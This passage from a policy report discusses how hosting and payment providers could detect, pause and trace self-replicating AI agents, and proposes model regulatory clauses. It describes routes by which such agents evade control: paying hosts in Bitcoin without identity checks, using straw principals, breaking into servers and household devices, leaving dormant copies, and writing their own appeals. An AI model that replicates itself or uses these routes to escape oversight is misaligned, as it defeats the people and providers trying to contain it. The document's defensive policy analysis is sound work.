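If a mistaken suspension costs a business $500, suspending all 1,000 flagged accounts would cost about $500,000, six times what the baker lost in the previous section's example. Reviewing the accounts first would be cheaper but slow. At 20 minutes each, the time the Bureau allowed for an identity check, one person would need about eight weeks to review them all, while Palisade's agents needed less than an hour to make a copy.

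A second, independent test with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 10 but raise the chance of missing the replicator from 10 to 19 per cent. The tests are also unlikely to be independent, because if one detector flags a company for adding servers quickly, another probably will too.

The host could instead leave flagged accounts' existing servers running but stop the accounts from renting more until staff have reviewed them. A growing business would have to wait, but its customers would not lose service. The host could also use the detector more aggressively after a credible warning. If the replicator's copies already occupied 100 of the 100,000 accounts, the same detector would produce only about 11 false alarms for each true one.

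### Suspending service, keeping evidence and warning others

Once a host has good evidence of a replica, it should pause the server before deleting anything. Some of the evidence of who launched the replica may exist only in the server's working memory, which is lost when the server shuts down. Saving the memory and disk preserves that evidence, but if the agent runs on secure hardware, as Spore.fun's did, the host may get only encrypted data.

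Pausing an account may not end the incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing an AI system from eliminating the threat, because a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices. If a host restores the import firm's account before anyone has found those copies, they could use the firm's money and passwords to spread again. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, which operators can reset quickly, for accidental loss of control, and deliberate, authorised escalation when a system works against the people trying to stop it. A host could safely automate a short pause on one account, but a public authority should decide whether to close a whole data centre, because that would cut off hospitals and other customers.

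Other hosts need to know what to look for. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have let a provider with good security practices seek an exemption from the identification requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* explains that membership of a group that shares abuse data would have counted in the provider's favour. Hosts could share a replicating agent's wallet addresses and digital fingerprints of its harness. A fingerprint of the weights would be less useful, since it would match every innocent customer who runs the same open model. A shared list would also spread any mistakes in it, so a host should treat another's warning as a reason to investigate and decide for itself whether to suspend the account.

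### Replicators that providers cannot reach

These measures help only if the agent uses a provider that takes part. In the purchase that Dogariu and Pouwelse describe, the buyer pays in Bitcoin and receives a digital token that gives access to a server, without any identity check. A legislature could require one, but some hosts would ignore the rule or leave the jurisdiction.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that the 2024 proposal would not cover providers outside the United States because they are beyond the Bureau's jurisdiction. It recommended common rules with allies. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem by using American control over advanced chips to regulate data centres abroad. Commerce could in principle also attach identity checks to those chips. Older and consumer processors, which are enough for many small models, would remain harder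 to control.

A person fronting for an AI can defeat identity checks even at a careful hosting provider. He et al. acknowledge that the registered person may be a straw principal, who is legally identifiable but not actually responsible. Someone might lend their name for $50 without knowing what the account is for. Investigators would at least have a person to question, and the number of accounts per person could be limited.

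Stolen computers leave a much larger gap, because the agent rents nothing and may pay nobody. Palisade's experiment and the adaptive worm experiment both used this route. If the victim rents the machine from a cloud company, the company may notice the extra use and warn the victim. A television box in someone's home has no cloud host, so an internet provider may be the only company able to notice.

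| How the replicator gets a computer | What a host can do | What a payment company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from a compliant host and pays by card | Identify the customer and suspend the account | Trace and block payments |
| Rents through a human front | Find the front and suspend the account | Follow the money past the front |
| Rents with stablecoins from a host without identity checks | Little, unless the law reaches the host | Issuer can freeze the tokens |
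| Rents with Bitcoin from the same host | Little, unless the law reaches the host | Exchange can act if the agent converts the money |
| Breaks into a rented server | Isolate the server and warn its tenant | Nothing, unless the agent also buys services |
| Spreads across household devices | Nothing, because there is no host | Nothing, unless the agent also buys services |

Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-funding agents rarer but cannot prevent them entirely. Making them rarer is still worthwhile, since copies that have to move between unreliable hosts should multiply more slowly. But the controls would do little against replicators that break into computers instead of renting them, which are the kind that experiments have demonstrated best.

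### Costs and a right of appeal

Cloud companies and their allies opposed the 2024 proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also predicted that the measures would not work. The critics have a point about determined hackers, who can buy a false identity. But an agent that copies itself as a shortcut in an ordinary task may be less prepared, so an identity check could stop it more often.

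The rule would burden small firms. Most of the companies represented in i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) are small or medium-sized. The Bureau estimated that a provider would spend an average of 274 hours learning the rule and setting up its programme, and 91 hours a year after that. At a host with three employees, the initial work would occupy one of them for almost seven weeks. The Bureau refused to exempt small providers because attackers would use them. It did offer to let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme, which would spare them much of the work.

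Every identity check also creates a file that someone can steal or misuse. He and colleagues argue that people who run agents have good reason not to reveal their names to every platform, because platforms can exploit what they learn. Splitting the information between two holders reduces this danger, but it would do little to reassure people who distrust the government if government bodies hold both halves.

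Finally, a wrongly suspended customer needs a way back. The Bureau would have required providers to set out how they would help legitimate customers who failed an identity check. A customer whose agent merely resembles a replicator needs similar protection. The specimen clause could add:

> **Illustration**
>
> (16) A company that rents out processors for running AI models, or sells inference, must verify who is responsible for an account before charges to the account exceed $100. It may rely on another company's check. It may reveal the person's identity only with that person's consent or under a legal order.
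>
> (17) A host with good reason to believe that an account is running an unauthorised copy must pause the copy, save its memory and disk for 90 days, and notify the regulator and the responsible person. An automatic alarm alone is not good reason. The host must send other hosts the technical signs of the copy, but not the responsible person's name. If the responsible person objects, someone who did not make the decision must review it within two working days.

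At $1 an hour, a copy would reach the $100 limit in about four days. It could then open another account, but a series of accounts that each stop just short of $100 would be worth checking. Paragraph (17) gives the right of appeal to the responsible person because the agent may control the account's email address and could otherwise write a persuasive objection itself.
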